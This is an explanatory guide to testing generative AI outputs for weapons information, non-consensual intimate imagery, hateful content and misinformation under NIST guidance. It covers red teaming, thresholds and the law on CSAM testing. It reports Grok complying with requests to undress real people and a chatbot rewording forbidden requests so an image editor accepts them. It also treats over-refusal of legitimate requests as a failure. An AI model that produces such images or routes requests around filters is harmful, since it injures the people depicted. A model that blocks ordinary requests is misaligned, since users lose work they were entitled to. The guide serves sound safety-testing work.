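# Testing generative AI outputs for CBRN information, non-consensual intimate imagery, hateful content and misinformation

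## The NIST guidance and the terms it uses

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video on request. Some of their output can be dangerous or unlawful, such as help making or obtaining a weapon, a sexual image of a real person who never agreed to it, abuse aimed at an ethnic group, or a false story that reads like news. Organisations that build these systems or offer them to the public therefore test them by feeding in inputs and judging each output against a written policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk that covers this testing.

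NIST refers to this kind of testing most directly in one line of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), numbered NIST AI 600-1 and usually known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. In that line, coded MG-2.2-005, NIST suggests that organisations use "due diligence" to check what a generative AI system produces for "harmful content", for "potential misinformation" and for material that involves CBRN or NCII. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and NCII for non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning intimate images of a real, identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent.

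The code gives the action's place in the document. MG stands for Manage, one of four functions into which NIST divides the management of AI risk; 2.2 is a subcategory of Manage; and 005 marks the fifth of nine actions in that subcategory. The subcategory concerns mechanisms that "sustain the value of deployed AI systems", so NIST has placed output checks among the things an organisation does with a system already in use. The roles NIST lists for the subcategory are deployment, impact assessment, governance and oversight, and operation and monitoring. It does not list development or TEVV (test, evaluation, validation and verification). The action therefore applies at least as much to a deployer, the company that offers a model to users in a product, as to the developer that built the model.

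NIST also tags each action with the relevant risks from a list of twelve. MG-2.2-005 is tagged for CBRN information; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and what NIST calls Harmful Bias and Homogenization. It has no tag for Information Integrity, the heading under which NIST discusses misinformation, even though the action mentions misinformation. NIST doesn't explain the omission, which may be an oversight. Anyone who searches the profile by the Information Integrity tag will miss this action.

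### The four functions

The profile takes its four functions from NIST's older, more general *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which it applies to generative AI. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and lines of responsibility, and applies at every stage. Map means establishing the context: what the system is for, who will use it, which laws apply and what could go wrong. Measure is testing and evaluation. Manage covers the decisions that follow, such as whether to release, restrict, repair or withdraw a system, and monitoring after release.

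For a company about to launch an image generator, writing a rule against sexual images of real people belongs to Govern. Working out that some users will upload photographs of classmates or colleagues belongs to Map. Counting how often the generator complies with a forbidden request belongs to Measure, and postponing the launch until the count falls belongs to Manage. Analysing outputs seems to fit Measure, and most of NIST's advice on how to do it is there, but MG-2.2-005 is under Manage, some pages away and with no cross-reference.

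### What each class of content covers

NIST does not define "harmful content" separately in the profile, but it does define each of the tags on the action, and these are the best guide to what it means by the term.

The CBRN class covers easier access to, or synthesis of, "materially nefarious information or design capabilities" related to CBRN weapons or to other dangerous materials and agents. The word "capabilities" widens the class beyond text. NIST has in mind both chatbots and the specialised models, trained on scientific data, that help design molecules or organisms. In July 2024 it judged that the language models of the time gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine did, but it recommended continuing to monitor what AI tools can contribute and which data and tools they can reach.

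NIST's category of dangerous, violent or hateful content includes material that incites, radicalises or threatens, as well as recommendations to commit self-harm or break the law. For hateful, disparaging and stereotyping content, NIST describes the risk as difficulty in controlling the public's exposure to it. Stereotyping also falls under Harmful Bias and Homogenization, which probably explains why MG-2.2-005 has that tag as well.

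NIST's class of obscene, degrading or abusive content includes synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and NCII of adults. The two are divided by age, so a sexual deepfake of a child counts as CSAM. NIST notes that synthetic CSAM does harm even when it doesn't resemble an actual child, because it diverts investigators from searching for real victims.

Information integrity concerns content that fails to separate fact from opinion or fiction, or to acknowledge uncertainty, and content that someone could use in a large deception campaign. NIST distinguishes misinformation, which a person or system may spread unintentionally, from disinformation, which is intended to deceive or cause harm. Much misinformation from chatbots begins as confidently stated falsehoods, which NIST calls confabulation and others call hallucination. A tester who has only the output can establish that it is false,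 but usually cannot determine the intention behind it, because that depends on who asked for the text and why.

All four definitions are comparative. NIST writes of "eased access", "eased production" and a "lowered barrier to entry", and each phrase implies that the same thing was harder without the system. NIST notes elsewhere in the profile that the notion of harm presumes such a baseline. Most output testing has no baseline. It counts violations, meaning outputs that break the written policy, and a violation may contain only information already found in a library book. To make the comparison, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the AI system than with the other resources open to them. The difference between violations and uplift matters a great deal for CBRN content. Uplift studies cost far more than counting violations, however, and are often irrelevant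 for hateful text or intimate images because the output is itself the harm.

### Suggestions without numbers

The actions in the profile are suggestions for voluntary use. NIST adds that not every action suits every organisation and that implementation will vary with the risk, the system and the stage of the system's life cycle. For MG-2.2-005, NIST sets no sample size, metric or pass mark, and does not state who should examine the outputs or what to do about a bad result.

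Other actions fill part of the gap. The table lists the most useful ones, with NIST's wording condensed.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What it adds to MG-2.2-005 |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and review them in "go/no-go" decisions on release | A pass mark, chosen by the organisation |
| GV-1.4-001 | Establish policies and mechanisms that stop systems generating CSAM, NCII or unlawful content | A rule that an output can break |
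| MS-1.3-003 | Verify that the people who run red teaming and similar exercises do not also develop the same model | Separation of testers from developers |
| MS-2.6-006 | Verify that the system deals properly with malicious or illegal queries, including those about creating weapons | Hostile inputs |
| MS-2.6-007 | Regularly evaluate how vulnerable the safety measures are to circumvention | Tests of the safeguards |
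| MS-2.11-001 | Apply benchmarks that fit the use case to quantify bias and hateful content, and document their limits | Repeatable measurement |
| MS-2.11-002 | Measure how common denigrating content is in deployment, for instance by hand-labelling a sample of traffic | Evidence from real use |
| MS-2.13-001 | Model the measurement error in pre-deployment metrics and document bias and variance | A statement of how far to trust the result |
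| MG-2.2-001 | Compare outputs with risk tolerances, guidelines and principles defined in advance | A standard for judging outputs |
| MG-3.2-005 | Install filters against harmful, false or illegal content, including CSAM and NCII | A safeguard that testers can examine |
| MG-4.1-002 | Set up monitoring after deployment, especially for confabulation, CBRN and cyber risks, and evaluate how well it works | Checks after release |

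Together these make a reasonable outline of a testing programme, but they leave every number to the organisation. A company could set its threshold at five violations in a hundred outputs or at one in a million, and either would fit GV-1.3-002. A customer or regulator therefore learns rather little from a company's statement that it "follows NIST AI 600-1" unless the company also discloses its thresholds, inputs and results.

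The coverage is also uneven. MS-2.6-006 and MS-2.6-007, the actions on malicious queries and circumvention, have tags only for CBRN and information security. Only three actions in the Measure function have the tag for obscene, degrading or abusive content, and they concern new measurement methods in general, the wellbeing of workers exposed to such material, and the inspection of training data. No Measure action suggests testing a system's outputs for NCII, and MG-2.2-005 is the only place in the profile where NIST names NCII as something to analyse outputs for. NIST gives misinformation more attention, but a large share of the actions under Information Integrity concern provenance, which means tracking where content came from. The profile emphasises provenance because the public working group that advised NIST confined itself to governance, provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident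 disclosure.

Jessica Newman, director of the AI Security Initiative at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, complained in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* that NIST had ignored requests from many groups for a risk category on jobs and the workplace. But she was pleased that the final version included threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might misuse a system and how.

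### NIST's doubts about testing

In Appendix A of the profile, NIST concedes that the tests it recommends may not work well. It writes that existing pre-deployment processes for generative AI "may be inadequate, non-systematically applied", or mismatched to the settings in which people will use the system. For example, passing a professional licensing exam does not show that a model is valid or reliable in that profession, because examiners designed the exam for humans. Jailbreaking attempts, which use prompts written to get round a system's controls, may reveal striking failures without systematically assessing reliability.

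NIST attributes much of the difficulty of testing to differences between laboratory conditions and real-world use. Benchmarks use fixed inputs, but real users phrase the same request in many ways, and generative models are sensitive to phrasing. People also use the same model for very different purposes, so results from one setting may not apply in another. NIST therefore advises organisations, in action MS-2.5-001, not to extrapolate a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal assessments.

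To address this, NIST proposes supplementing laboratory tests with "structured public feedback", which consists of consultation with affected groups, field tests under conditions close to deployment, and red teaming. It suggests using this feedback to calibrate the conventional measurements, but does not explain how to reconcile the two when they disagree. They often will, because a field test with ordinary users and a benchmark full of hostile prompts sample quite different behaviour. The admission is also more than two years old, and NIST has since published a good deal on measurement. Still, it is unusually frank for a guidance document and worth keeping in mind when reading any test report.

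### Due diligence, audits, benchmarks and red teaming

NIST uses "due diligence" in MG-2.2-005 without defining it. Elsewhere in the profile, the phrase and similar terms refer to vetting suppliers and training data, which suggests the ordinary business sense of reasonable inquiry, in proportion to the risk, before relying on something. In that sense, due diligence testing of outputs is reasonable, documented checking of what a system produces, by or for the organisation responsible for it. The term describes a standard of care but doesn't specify how to test.

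An audit is an examination against stated criteria that leaves evidence another person can check. It may be internal or independent. An organisation that tests diligently can still fail an audit if it kept no record of which inputs it used or why it classed an output as harmless.

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring rule, so it can be used to compare two systems or two versions of one system. Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people or software search for harmful or unintended behaviour and adapt as they go. NIST describes it as a structured exercise to probe a system for flaws, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. The red team may consist of members of the public, experts in a field such as medicine or biotechnology, a mixture of both, or people working with a generative model. NIST notes that using a model can cost less than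 using people alone, and that people and models may be good at eliciting different kinds of harm.

In an invented example, a retailer adds a chatbot to its app, using a model from an outside developer. Its staff run a benchmark of 1,000 inputs, and a grader marks 12 of the outputs as violations. The grader decides whether each output breaks the policy, and may be a person, a classifier (software that sorts content into categories) or another language model. The violation rate for that set of inputs is 12 divided by 1,000, or 1.2 per cent. This does not estimate the rate among customers' chats, because customers do not send the benchmark's inputs.

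The retailer then hires a red team, which in two days finds three ways to make the chatbot produce racist abuse. These findings prove that the failures exist and give the retailer something to fix, but they don't provide a failure rate, because the red team searched for failures and didn't count the other outputs. Later an auditor uses the written policy to regrade 100 of the stored outputs and reports how often the original grader was wrong. The retailer's due diligence consists of all this work and a documented decision about what to do next.

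Suppose it tightens its safeguards, the measures that stop harmful output, such as training a model to refuse or filtering inputs and outputs. The violation rate falls to 0.2 per cent, but the chatbot now also refuses to tell a customer which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. Blocking a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and a test made up only of harmful requests will never detect it.

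### The standing of the guidance in December 2026

NIST wrote the profile because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 instructed the Commerce Department to produce a generative AI companion to the framework. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the profile. The framework itself has a firmer legal basis, because Congress directed NIST to develop it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Neither document is legally binding on its own. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, describes the framework as non-binding and voluntary.

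The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 challenged the content more directly. According to NIST, the plan tasked it with revising the framework to eliminate references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST said a revised version was in progress. In June 2026, its *AI Risk Management Framework* page had the same notice and still offered the July 2024 profile as the companion for generative AI. The only new item there was a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a separate profile on critical infrastructure.

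In NIST's account, the instruction applies to the framework and does not mention the profile. If NIST makes the same edits to the profile, the words "potential misinformation" in MG-2.2-005 are an obvious candidate for deletion, and the Information Integrity class would need rewriting. The instruction does not cover the references to CBRN material and NCII. An organisation that tests for misinformation would be prudent to base that testing on its own policy, so that it does not depend on NIST's wording.

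The names of the bodies involved have changed twice. NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute after the Biden order. NIST (2025) reported in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order's number and title appear on a NASA page, *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), which NASA updated after the order. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write AI.

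CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its role looks much the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. NIST described CAISI the same way in 2025, except with "AI" where it now uses "SI". Control over the center may be shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors.

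The framework belongs to a different part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, and has kept its title. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST had renamed by 30 September 2026, still lists it as the "AI Risk Management Framework". Anyone looking for current guidance should search under both abbreviations.

Six further NIST publications bear on the testing of outputs:

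- **NIST AI 100-4**, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (final, November 2024), surveys ways to label, trace and detect AI-generated material and to prevent synthetic CSAM and NCII.
- **NIST AI 700-2** (final, November 2025) reports on the pilot of ARIA, a NIST programme that combines model testing, red teaming and field testing.
- **NIST AI 800-1**, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (second public draft, January 2025), concerns what developers can do about deliberate misuse of their models.
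- **NIST AI 800-2**, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (initial public draft, January 2026), covers the design, running and reporting of benchmarks.
- **NIST AI 800-3**, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (final, February 2026), deals with the uncertainty in benchmark results.
- **NIST AI 800-4**, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (final, March 2026), maps the gaps in monitoring after release.

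The newest addition to the guidance, SP 2400-801, covers how to measure uplift and uses the new vocabulary and a new numbering. CAISSI announced the initial public draft on 24 November 2026 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

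## Deciding what to test and what counts as a failure

Before sending any inputs, testers need to know which version of the system they are examining, what counts as a violation and how many violations the organisation will accept. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement of the draft NIST AI 800-2, places defining the objective before running any test and lists both deployers and developers among the intended readers. A later NIST draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, gives organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

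### The model, its safeguards or the finished product

NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) suggests that red teams consider testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a downstream product. A weakness can appear in only some of these tests.

Testing without safeguards shows what the model can produce if its safeguards fail. This matters most for CBRN content, where a single success could do great harm and where, as NIST concedes, safeguards are often brittle. It also matters to a developer that plans to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because people who download them can retrain the model to stop refusing. But ordinary users never interact with this version, and few outside testers do, because developers usually train refusal into the model.

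Testing with the safeguards on shows how often refusals and filters let harmful content through, but it doesn't cover whatever the deployer adds. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) ran one safety benchmark on two public-facing chatbots at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and got notably different responses because of the chatbots' configuration and context. They also cite experiments in which document retrieval made models less safe, and others in which small changes to the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) did too.

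Testing the finished product captures all this. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to reach the system the way users do and to reproduce its filters, tools and memory in an isolated environment. For an image editor, the test should include uploading photos. A private person's face is usually not in the model's training data, so a tester who only types descriptions will miss most of the risk that people will use the editor to make intimate images of classmates and colleagues.

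A product can pass testing because of one good filter even if the underlying model complies with harmful requests, and nobody finds out until a user gets round the filter. A failed test doesn't show which component was at fault. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore recommends testing the whole application first and then its components. That order seems right for a release decision, which is about the product. NIST made a similar choice in its ARIA pilot, defining what it evaluates as an application it can reach through an interface (NIST, 2025).

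### Who tests, and when old results expire

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each organisation take responsibility for the risks on which it has enough information and capability to act, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. Developers can test a model without safeguards and can afford to hire biologists, so in-depth CBRN testing falls to them. Deployers know their users, system prompt and upload features, so they test the product. A deployer can start from its supplier's results, but those results describe the supplier's configuration, which may differ from the deployer's.

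They also go out of date. Many deployers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), and even harmless examples can weaken its refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two general question-and-answer datasets after removing all safety-related questions. Each fine-tuned version complied with substantially more of 440 unsafe instructions than the original model did. When the researchers instead trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose much less, which suggests that the new content caused the harm, rather than the training process itself.

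The scores were also unstable. In the most extreme case, versions that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes chance choices during training) complied with 73 or 82 per cent of the instructions, a gap of about 40 prompts. The models had one billion and seven billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, so the figures may not apply to those systems. It is probably still worth testing the exact version that will ship, and testing it more than once.

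*SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety after harmless fine-tuning, found that harmful behaviour returned while outputs often followed prompts as well as before and looked as good or better. Quality checks therefore won't reveal the problem, and *SPQR* treats testing at release as insufficient on its own. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that researchers often measure safety after fine-tuning without checking whether the model can still perform its task.

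A model needs new tests when it is put to a new use, even if it has not changed. IMDA gives the example of a user who asks for emotional support. A travel chatbot may reasonably decline, but the same refusal from a mental health chatbot would be harmful.

### Turning a category into a rule

"No hateful content" names only a category, so two graders could disagree about whether the same output breaks the rule without either being wrong. A usable rule describes features that a grader can see, lists the exceptions and gives examples of both violations and acceptable outputs. For hateful text, the description and exception might read: "The output, in its own voice, demeans people or calls for harm to them because of a listed characteristic. Quotation in order to report, explain or condemn is not a violation."

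The next step is to set severity levels. GovTech's policy, as Goh and colleagues describe it, has separate levels of hateful content for discriminatory language, which might lead to a warning, and outright hate speech, which might lead to an immediate ban. They advise adding finer distinctions only when they lead to different responses. This is good advice because each extra level gives graders another boundary to disagree about.

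Each class of content resists this treatment in its own way.

**CBRN.** The rule has to depend on what an output would enable, such as specific practical help with making, obtaining or spreading an agent. A ban on discussing dangerous pathogens would block a nursing textbook. Much of the relevant knowledge is useful, and much of it is public, as NIST points out in the Generative AI Profile. In the AI 800-1 draft, NIST sorts capabilities into "predominantly harmful", "high-impact dual-use" and "mixed dual-use". Help with spreading an agent falls in the first group and literature review in the last. Laboratory troubleshooting falls in the second, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker might want the same answer. For that group, NIST suggests access controls, such as checking a user's identity and institution, so the same output could be a violation for an anonymous user and acceptable for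 a verified one.

In tests for non-consensual intimate imagery, a grader cannot tell from a nude image whether the person shown agreed to it, or even whether the person exists. Testers therefore have to replace consent with something observable, and the simplest rule is to forbid any nude or sexualised edit of a photograph of a real person, whatever the user claims. This rule blocks some edits that consenting adults want, and it requires graders to see the uploaded photograph alongside the output. Legal definitions differ from any such rule but set the minimum it must cover.

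**Hateful text.** The same slur may appear in an abusive message, a victim's testimony or a court report, so graders need to see the request and the conversation as well as the output. Goh and colleagues suggest taking the list of protected characteristics from national anti-discrimination law. This list defines who can be a target but doesn't help graders judge tone. IMDA warns that sarcasm and coded language can be as harmful as open abuse and harder to detect. It also notes that a joke about religious dietary rules may be harmless in one society and blasphemous in another.

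Graders checking for false claims need an agreed, dated source of truth, such as the electoral authority's website on the day of the test. They also need a third verdict besides true and false, "unsettled", for claims the source does not resolve. Otherwise they will grade those claims by their own opinions. The policy should separate false answers to honest questions from false articles written on request, because they come from different prompts and need different fixes.

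### Threat profiles and thresholds

NIST's AI 800-1 draft has the fullest official account of how to get from a feared harm to a release decision. It begins with threat profiles, which developers should write before training a model. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model helps with each task, and the resulting harm.

Two hypothetical users show how much a model's contribution to harm can vary. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs a photograph, an edit and a way to share it. Only the edit is difficult, and the model supplies nearly all the skill the teenager lacks. A group that wants a biological weapon must complete a long series of tasks, many of them physical, and the model may help with only a few. A violation in the weapons case is only one piece of evidence about the risk, which also depends on materials,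 skill and time.

For each profile, NIST asks developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm compared with what the actor could do using existing tools. They then choose safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. NIST suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk estimated before release and the risk expected in the real world, since attackers may later learn new ways to misuse the model or bypass its safeguards. The margin should be wider where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. If developers still can't manage the risk adequately, they should consider changing or delaying the release.

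NIST gives no figure for tolerable risk. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) put risk thresholds first among its five requested changes. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that the consultation closed in March 2025, and the only later development it lists is that NIST was processing the responses. NIST's draft covers only deliberate misuse, so it excludes errors a chatbot makes in ordinary use.

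Organisations must therefore set their own pass marks, and few published examples exist. According to IMDA, GovTech's testing service, Litmus, has a default pass mark of 95 per cent safe responses on 1,600 prompts, which agencies can adjust. The default is based on the assumptions that most users are benign and that no application can resist every creative attack. An application could pass with 80 unsafe responses, and the overall score would not show whether all 80 concern the same subject. In high-stakes cases, GovTech therefore investigates even a single failure, regardless of the overall score.

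IMDA calls such absolute limits "hard-gates". It sets the benchmark threshold at zero for illegal content, such as child sexual exploitation, and for high-stakes topics, such as self-harm. It adds that a pass means only that the developer has dealt with the known cases. Where no absolute limit is obvious, IMDA recommends comparing the product with an earlier version, the underlying model, similar products or a human doing the same work. Comparison is convenient, but a product may match its competitors and still be unsafe.

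For the less severe classes, expected use is a better starting point. If a product receives N requests a month, a share p of them seek forbidden content, and the system complies with a share v of those, the expected number of violations a month is N × p × v. An organisation that will tolerate at most T violations a month can divide T by N × p to get its highest acceptable violation rate.

The formula works poorly for determined attackers because they try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). That may be tolerable for a hateful paragraph, but one success may be all the attacker wants when the output is an intimate image or serious help with a weapon. A single acceptable failure rate for all four classes would be too lax for some content or too strict to achieve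 for the rest.

The organisation also needs a separate limit on the share of legitimate requests that the system may block, because a chatbot that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero. IMDA treats over-refusal as a failure in its own right. How high to set the limit depends on whom each kind of error harms. A person whose holiday photograph the editor rejects can use other software, but the victim of a fake nude can't withdraw the image. A less obvious problem is that strict filtering of hateful text can block people who report or describe abuse, because they often have to quote it.

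### An illustrative case

Suppose a company sells clubs, schools and charities software for making newsletters and flyers. It plans to add an image editor and a chatbot, both built on other firms' models. The chatbot can answer questions, draft text and send instructions to the image editor. The figures in this example are invented.

The company decides to test uploads, long conversations and the link between chatbot and editor in the finished product, with its filters on. It will repeat part of the test with its own filters off to see how much the results depend on them. It leaves expert CBRN testing to the chatbot's supplier and asks for the results, but checks that its own system prompt hasn't weakened the chatbot's refusals. It will test again whenever the model, system prompt, filters or user group changes.

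The company expects 400,000 chats and 100,000 image edits a month. It guesses that one edit in a thousand, or 100 a month, will be an attempt to undress someone. Litmus's default of 5 per cent unsafe responses would mean five victims a month, so the company sets a hard gate. It expects 400 requests for hateful text and will tolerate four lesser violations, or 1 per cent. It will accept two errors in 2,000 answers about voting, health and emergencies, and 800 errors in answers to the 40,000 other factual questions.

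| Content | What counts as a violation | Highest violation rate | Highest over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Specific practical help with making, obtaining or spreading a weapon or agent | Zero in the test | 5% |
| Intimate images | Any nude or sexualised edit of a real person's photograph, whatever the user claims | Zero in the test | 10% |
| Hateful text, severe | A call for violence or exclusion because of a listed characteristic | Zero in the test | 3% |
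| Hateful text, lesser | A slur or demeaning stereotype in the output's own voice | 1% | 3% |
| False claims, high stakes | A contradiction of the named official source on voting, health or emergencies | 0.1% | 5% |
| False claims, other | A contradiction of the agreed reference work | 2% | 5% |

The company releases a feature only if it passes every hard gate and the upper end of the margin of error for each measured rate is below the limit. A named executive who does not manage the product signs the decision. The company fixes the thresholds before testing, which IMDA recommends to prevent them from being changed to suit the results. IMDA also allows an organisation to relax a threshold afterwards with proper justification, such as a new downstream safeguard. The company permits this in writing for the percentage limits, but never for the hard gates.

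The chatbot's hate filter fails at first. On its loose setting, it lets through 1.5 per cent of hateful requests and blocks 1 per cent of legitimate ones. On its strict setting, the figures are 0.5 and 9 per cent. With 8,000 legitimate requests a month that mention race or religion, the strict setting would prevent four hateful texts and block 640 more newsletters about things like Black history or a synagogue's open day. Neither setting meets both limits, so the company has to improve the filter itself.

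The image editor needs a different test because the law may forbid testers to create the images at all. The company therefore stops each edit before the picture appears and counts an accepted request as a violation. The editor accepts none of 600 forbidden requests sent directly, but it accepts two when the chatbot rewords the same requests and passes them on. Under the release rule, the company can launch the editor on its own. The chatbot must wait for its repaired hate filter, and it can then launch only without access to the editor until the link between them passes a new test.

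## What testers may lawfully generate, keep and report

The newsletter company in the last example stops each edit before a picture appears, because the picture itself could be illegal. Few other kinds of software testing have this problem. A tester can usually keep a chatbot's racist paragraph in a spreadsheet until someone grades it. But if an image model produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the tester has made it and the employer is storing it, and in many countries both acts are crimes whatever the purpose of the test. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), from the British charity that finds and removes such material, points out that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal imagery.

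The law therefore affects which inputs a test may use, whether the system may finish generating an output, who may view that output and how long the file may be kept.

### No immunity in the United States

US federal law forbids producing, distributing and possessing CSAM, including computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child and ordinary pictures altered to show an identifiable child sexually. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that the First Amendment protects purely virtual images, based on no real child, unless they are obscene. This exception is of little use to testers, who cannot know in advance whether an output will resemble a real child or whether a jury would find it obscene. It also applies only in the US. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts American and British law on such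 images.

NIST stated in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) that companies have no legal immunity for red teaming their models for CSAM. Nearly a year later, Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, still found no federal protection for companies or researchers who want to run these tests.

Federal law gives a narrow defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them, or reports them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This might help a tester who unexpectedly generates one such image. But the defence covers only possession, not production, and a deliberate testing programme could generate more than two images in its first hour.

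So developers test indirectly, for instance by checking separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict nude adults. Even that work is slow. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, told Mithani that when one of its own models performs badly, its engineers must wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review CSAM. Thorn's David Rust-Smith said the organisation would do more red teaming if there weren't "so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky.

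### The argument over a safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, has repeatedly called for a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from prosecution if they keep to set conditions. The argument is that offenders try everything to get illegal images out of a model, while the people responsible for stopping them have to guess which attempts would succeed. Developers also need to run an attack to confirm that their fix for it works.

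xAI added image and video editing to its chatbot Grok on Christmas Eve 2025, and users soon asked it to strip real women and children in photographs down to bikinis or worse. Grok often complied. Pfefferkorn (2026) recounts the episode in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* and wants Congress to protect developers who test responsibly from legal risk. It is far from clear, though, that legal risk caused this failure. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with the proposal but doubts that xAI has much interest in a safer model. A safe harbour would remove one reason not to test, but it would not require companies to test.

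The main worry about immunity is that an offender could pose as a safety worker to generate CSAM. In Mithani's article, Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but also academics and other outsiders who test products without the maker's agreement. Pfefferkorn has also heard the objection on Capitol Hill that safer red teaming would help Big Tech, which some legislators would rather punish.

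Mithani sets out several ways to protect testers. A statute would give the firmest protection. The Justice Department could instead publish a "comfort letter", as it did in effect in 2022 when it adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. An executive order could also provide protection, but a later administration could withdraw either the letter or the order. Individual companies could also make private agreements with the department, though Pfefferkorn thinks this approach would not scale.

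Legislators have so far done little to protect testers from liability under laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Arkansas is among the states that have written an exception for adversarial testing into their CSAM laws, but a state exception doesn't protect testers from federal charges. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 against state AI regulation appears to leave state laws on AI-generated CSAM alone, according to *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* (Pfefferkorn, 2025). In Congress, Senator Cornyn, a sponsor of the PROACTIV AI Data Act, says the bill would give limited liability protection to companies that follow best practices for screening training data. That protection would cover known CSAM that a web crawler has picked up by accident, but not images that a model generates during a red-team exercise. Congress does not appear to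 have passed any protection for testers who generate such images.

### Britain's testing defence

The United Kingdom has gone further on paper. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, lets the Secretary of State create defences for people authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". These include investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether a technology can be used to create such material. The first purpose suits police and charities examining a model seized from an offender, while commercial developers need the second.

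The government first planned a power limited to tools for making child abuse images. It widened the clause in November 2025 to include extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images of adults. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), existing law either blocked companies from testing for these three kinds of material or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not find out when safeguards failed.

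The Act lists the offences that a defence may cover. The table gives those for England and Wales, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have parallel lists.

| Material | Offences on the list |
|---|---|
| CSAM | Making, sharing or possessing indecent photographs and photograph-like images of children; possessing other prohibited images of children; possessing a manual on child abuse; making, possessing or supplying a CSAM generator |
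| Extreme pornography | Possessing extreme pornographic images; possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation |
| Intimate images of adults | Sharing an intimate image; creating a fake one; asking someone else to create one |
| Other obscene material | Publishing an obscene article; sending indecent messages over a public network |

The list omits the offence, in another section of the same Act, of making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images. It also omits two new pornography offences, on sex between relatives and on sexual activity with a child under 16. The Secretary of State can add these offences by regulation.

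The offence of making or supplying a CSAM generator, which carries up to five years in prison, is on the list but had no commencement date in the published text of the Act. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. But the Act has no exemption for developers as such. Its wording protects them by requiring that the tool be "made or adapted for use" in creating such images.

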